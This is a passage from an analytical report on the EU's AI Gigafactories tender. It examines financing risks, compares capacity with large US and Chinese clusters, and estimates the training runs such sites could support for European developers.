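The Commission wants public authorities to act as an anchor customer, a large and reliable buyer whose commitment helps a company raise money. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, describes the purchases as "a strong public anchor" for much larger private investment. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to Quartz (2026). Thomas Reynaud, chief executive of Iliad, one of the bidders, told Maddyness that his company wanted public procurement rather than subsidies, and compared the arrangement to NASA's contracts with SpaceX. He hoped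 for "several hundred million euros in public orders".

A five-year contract with governments is good security for a loan. The public also pays only for working computers, so a failed project would cost taxpayers less than it would under a grant. But EuroHPC JU expects large discounts in return, which makes the contract worth less to a lender.

The size of the contract is a bigger problem. If a Lot 2 site buys €5.9 billion of computing equipment and writes it off over five years, a typical lifetime for AI chips, the equipment costs about €1.2 billion a year. Public customers would pay at most €400 million of that, so commercial customers would have to pay nearly €800 million a year, even before the costs of the building, electricity, staff and interest. If the Phase 2 money never arrives, the public contribution falls to €80 million a year. The consortium could then leave the site at its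 Phase 1 size, but it would already have paid for land and perhaps a grid connection suited to a much larger site.

Member states have been slow to provide even their half of the firm money. Eighteen signed the joint purchasing agreement, but in March companies warned that countries that had already finalised their 2026 budgets would struggle to commit money in time. EuroHPC JU later cited this difficulty as its reason for extending the Lot 1 deadline.

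Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public contribution as "guaranteed demand" and the plan as risky for Europe's technological independence. The tender rules give some grounds for this concern, because a consortium may rent capacity to large foreign cloud companies, which can run their own services on it without meeting all of the sovereignty conditions. These companies, unlike a new European provider, already have customers. Renting to them may therefore be the easiest way to fill a gigafactory, but it would leave less computing for the European developers the EU wants to support.

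## Comparison with the largest US and Chinese clusters, and what a gigafactory could train

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of the world's largest AI sites from satellite images, permits and company filings. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has the most computing capacity of any site the group tracks. Huawei's Horinger campus, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China.

### Colossus 2 and Horinger

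SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, owns Colossus 2 and shares it with the AI company Anthropic and the programming-tool maker Cursor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the cluster's computing capacity at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, its IT power at 946 MW and its cost at $35.8 billion. Workers began clearing land in February 2025. The first 110,000 chips were running eight months later, and by June 2026 the site had about 440,000.

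These figures are fairly reliable because SpaceX disclosed the chips in the filing for its stock market listing. It reported 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, 110,000 of the newer GB300 and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s, which together draw about 830 MW. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment to reach 946 MW. As a check, it counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimated that they could support about 850 MW.

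The estimate for Horinger involves more guesswork. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) identified four buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of AI equipment. One was not yet running, and reports suggest that only about 76% of the racks in the area are in use. Allowing for both, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 170 MW and a cost of $6.4 billion. To work out which chips fill the racks, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed a four-month delay between sale and installation. They estimated that there are about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each with 0.76 times the performance of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or 13% at the top of the range.

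| | Colossus 2 | Huawei Horinger | Lot 2 gigafactory at its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | operating | operating | planned, full size in 2029 at the earliest |
| Chips | 110,000 GB200 and 330,000 GB300 | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 910B | for example 22,000 GB300 or 13,800 Vera Rubin |
| H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's method | 1,112,000 | 81,000 | 56,000 (GB300) or 122,000 (Vera Rubin) |
| H100-equivalents, tender's method | about 1,900,000 | – | 100,000 |
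| IT power | 946 MW | 170 MW | 150 MW |
| Cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion | at least €4–5 billion |

The table has two rows for H100-equivalents because Epoch AI and the tender define the unit differently. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, 1,979 trillion operations per second. It leaves out memory bandwidth and 4-bit arithmetic, both of which count in the tender. A GPU in a GB300 rack is worth about 2.5 H100s by this method and 4.55 in the tender. For Nvidia's newer Rubin chip, Epoch AI's figure is the higher one. The projected chips and capacity of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) imply about 8.8 H100-equivalents per Rubin chip, compared with 7.26 in the tender. Depending on which of these chips it used, a large-scale gigafactory that only met its minimum would therefore have between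 5% and 11% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

Epoch AI's cost figures add little to its power figures, because it multiplies every site's IT power by the same rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. At the exchange rate used for AION, that is €33 million per MW, the same as the estimate for a minimum-size site in EuroHPC JU's tender. That estimate also includes running costs, which Epoch AI leaves out, so it may be slightly low.

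A gigafactory compares much better with Horinger. Huawei's chips need about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, against 0.85 kW at Colossus 2, so a European site with Nvidia chips could do more computing with less power. But Chinese developers have larger plans. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a DeepSeek site of roughly 1,000 MW that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. The article relies on people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

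### All seven sites together, and the outlook for 2028

The minimum power of the seven gigafactories adds up to 930 MW (4 × 120 + 3 × 150), slightly less than Colossus 2 alone. The gap in chips is wider, as the seven minimums total 600,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of Colossus 2's 1.9 million. The power comparison slightly overstates the EU's relative capacity, because the tender's IT load includes supporting systems such as cooling and Epoch AI's does not.

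The largest American sites will have grown further by the time the gigafactories reach full size. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. That is 15 times the minimum for a large-scale gigafactory and more than twice the total for all seven. The schedule could slip, as Microsoft already paused work on Fairwater's second phase in January 2025.

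Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that rate holds, companies will buy about six times as much new capacity per quarter in mid-2028 as they did in mid-2026, and a gigafactory of fixed size would be a correspondingly smaller part of the world's supply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the US share of the computing capacity installed since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, which leaves about 18% for Europe and the rest of the world.

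The computing capacity of the largest single site has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its list of planned sites suggests that growth will slow. The largest planned site, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, which implies that capacity would double about every ten months from mid-2026.

### How large a training run a gigafactory could support

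The amount of computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for one another, and during breakdowns. Utilisation of 40% is realistic for a large run. The tender's 85% target probably refers to the share of time the chips are busy, which is much easier to achieve.

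For 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and 100 days, the calculation is:

100,000 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

The next table varies these assumptions. The last three gigafactory rows use real chips that a consortium might install, converted with Epoch AI's 8-bit figures.

| Chips | Number format | Utilisation | Days | Total, in 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
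|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 16-bit | 40% | 100 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 H100s | 16-bit | 30% | 100 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 H100s | 16-bit | 50% | 100 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 H100s | 16-bit | 40% | 50 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 H100s | 16-bit | 40% | 180 | 6.2 |
| 100,000 H100s | 8-bit | 40% | 100 | 6.8 |
| 22,000 GB300 (Lot 2 minimum) | 8-bit | 40% | 100 | 3.8 |
| 13,800 Vera Rubin (Lot 2 minimum) | 8-bit | 40% | 100 | 8.3 |
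| 45,000 Vera Rubin (using all 150 MW) | 8-bit | 40% | 100 | 27 |
| All of Colossus 2 | 8-bit | 40% | 100 | 76 |

The 8-bit rows are probably the fairer comparison, since Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. They are still somewhat optimistic, because developers keep some steps in 16-bit, and utilisation tends to fall when the arithmetic gets faster but the network doesn't.

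The length of a training run is the easiest factor to change, within limits. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But a year-long run produces a model with a year-old design, while a competitor who started later could use better chips and methods.

The largest training run with a public estimate is the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Around 2029, four years after Grok 4, a gigafactory of the minimum size could complete a run of about that scale, a little smaller or larger depending on its chips.

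There seems to be no comparable estimate for a model released in 2026, because developers now disclose very little about their training. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 gives about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for mid-2026, seven times the 16-bit run calculated above. This extrapolation is plausible, since Colossus 2 could complete such a run in about 33 days. By mid-2028 the trend would require 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, but even Hyperion could perform only about 2.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 100 days, so either growth will slow or developers will train across several sites. Hyperion could still perform 30 times as much computation as a gigafactory with the minimum number of Vera Rubin chips.

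The row for 45,000 Vera Rubin chips gives the most favourable case. A consortium that filled its 150 MW with them could match the mid-2026 trend. The tender does not require this, and it awards no extra points for scale above 200,000 H100-equivalents, well below the 327,000 that these chips would provide. AION's announced 288,000 would come close.

A training run of 3.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would use about 3,400 times as much computing as training Lucie 7B did. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risks, and 100,000 H100s would pass that threshold in three days. But dozens of models will probably have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, so a run of this size would no longer be unusual.

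Developers often use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At that ratio, and with six FLOP per parameter per token, the run could train a model of 1.7 trillion parameters on 34 trillion tokens. The Commission's goal in April 2025 was "hundreds of trillions" of parameters. By the same rule, even a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 100,000 H100s about 960 years to train. However, many current models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which cuts the computing in proportion. If a 100-trillion-parameter model used 1% of its parameters at a time and learned from 34 trillion tokens, training would take 60 days. The feasibility of the Commission's target therefore depends heavily on the share of parameters used for each token, which the Commission didn't specify.

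### What the tender offers a developer of large models

These calculations assume that one developer has the entire site for 100 days. That is unlikely for a publicly funded project, because the tender now requires the sites to serve inference as well as training.

EuroHPC JU calls direct access to the chips Layer 1, the managed platforms Layer 2 and the ready-made services Layer 3. Layer 1 is for expert teams that install their own software. A team training a very large model would normally want this kind of access, but public buyers get it only as part of Layer 2. Layer 3 makes up 40–50% of their initial purchase and does not help with training models from scratch. The buyers can shift this mix by up to 10% in the first contract and change it further in later ones, so the split could move towards training if there were demand.

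The amount of chip time that public money buys is a tighter limit than the mix. A run on 100,000 H100s for 100 days takes 240 million chip-hours, which would cost €480 million at the €2 per hour assumed earlier. The firm public money for a large-scale site buys 200 million hours over five years, less than one such run needs. The 60% in Layer 2 would be enough for one run of about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, if no other public user trained anything in those five years. With the Phase 2 money, the total rises to a billion hours, and Layer 2's share would cover two or three of the 100,000-chip runs.

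The public share of a large-scale site in Phase 1 is about 11%, equivalent to the whole machine for six weeks a year. A developer would want to use the whole machine for six consecutive weeks, but the operator will have sold most of the other 89% to customers who expect their chips to be available every day. The tender provides for an undivided block only on a best-efforts basis, so the operator would probably be entitled to refuse because of its existing contracts.

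Private customers face no such limits, and one with enough money could rent most of a site for as long as it liked. That customer could be a large foreign cloud company, since the tender accepts such companies as anchor customers. The operator must still screen the final users of all capacity, including any that such a company resells, and a public governance body must approve contracts with non-EU customers that raise security concerns. These rules can keep out unwelcome customers, but they don't reserve any capacity for European developers of large models.

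### Who in Europe would train at this scale

Mistral, the French company that develops Europe's best-known language models, is the obvious candidate to use a gigafactory. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. A gigafactory would offer more than 30 times as much computing power. But Mistral has also been building its own capacity. In June 2025 it announced a site south of Paris with 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300). These would count as 62,000 to 82,000 H100-equivalents, the unit used in the tender, well above the 40,000 that a large-scale gigafactory needs in Phase 1. A gigafactory built to the minimum size would therefore be larger than Mistral's site only after Phase 2. Mistral is also not among AION's eight main partners.

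Public research groups have less computing of their own and more reason to use the sites, but they are much further from training at this scale. The run calculated above would take over 400 times as many chip-hours as Lucie 7B did. A team would also need enough data and engineers for the run, and computing for the many smaller experiments that precede it. Commercial developers have far more computing for such experiments. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed total power capacity that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, so 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 6% of its total.

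The strongest demand for very large sites in Europe may come from American companies. At Sines, in Portugal, the cloud company Nscale, which is also a partner in the Nordic and Baltic bid, is installing chips for Microsoft. The site had about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, and Epoch AI expects 470,000 by September 2027, before any gigafactory opens. Sines is evidence that companies can build at this scale fairly quickly within the EU when a customer with enough money has already committed to using the site.

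### The dispute over frontier training

Critics of the aim of training frontier models can point to the gigafactories' size and timing. Colossus 2 already has about 46 times the capacity of JUPITER, while a gigafactory would reach three to four times JUPITER's capacity, the level the Council thought necessary, only in 2029 or later, and only if the next EU budget provides the money. The first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 were running eight months after workers began clearing land beside an existing building, whereas a consortium has 18 months for its much smaller first phase. Critics could therefore argue that the EU should fund one site of a gigawatt or more instead of dividing its money among seven. That would clearly be difficult politically, because most member states would have to pay for a machine in another country.

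Defenders reply that Europe doesn't need the largest model to benefit. Training methods improve every year, so a run of 3.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2029 should produce a much better model than Grok 4, even if the best models are better still by then. Many uses don't require training a new model. A hospital or bank can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are publicly available, and fine-tune it on its own data at a site under European law. Such models are already very capable. In a test described by Bogaart and colleagues, one of them, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. But GLM comes from a Chinese company, so this approach replaces one foreign dependency with another unless European developers release open models of similar quality.

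The defenders' other main argument is that gigafactories would be useful for inference, and newer chips strengthen it. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A gigafactory with the latest hardware could therefore serve many more users than its count of H100-equivalents suggests. But several smaller sites could do the same work and might get grid connections sooner, so this argument supports more European computing in general rather than gigafactories in particular.

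A gigafactory would be best suited to training runs that are too large for Europe's current public machines but smaller than those at the frontier. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would occupy all of JUPITER for about four months, which its other users would be unlikely to accept. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish it in 29 days. A European developer could then train a large open or specialised model from scratch and, if the first attempt failed, correct it and try again within the same year. Whether many would do so depends on who pays, since even this smaller run would cost about €140 million at €2 per chip-hour.
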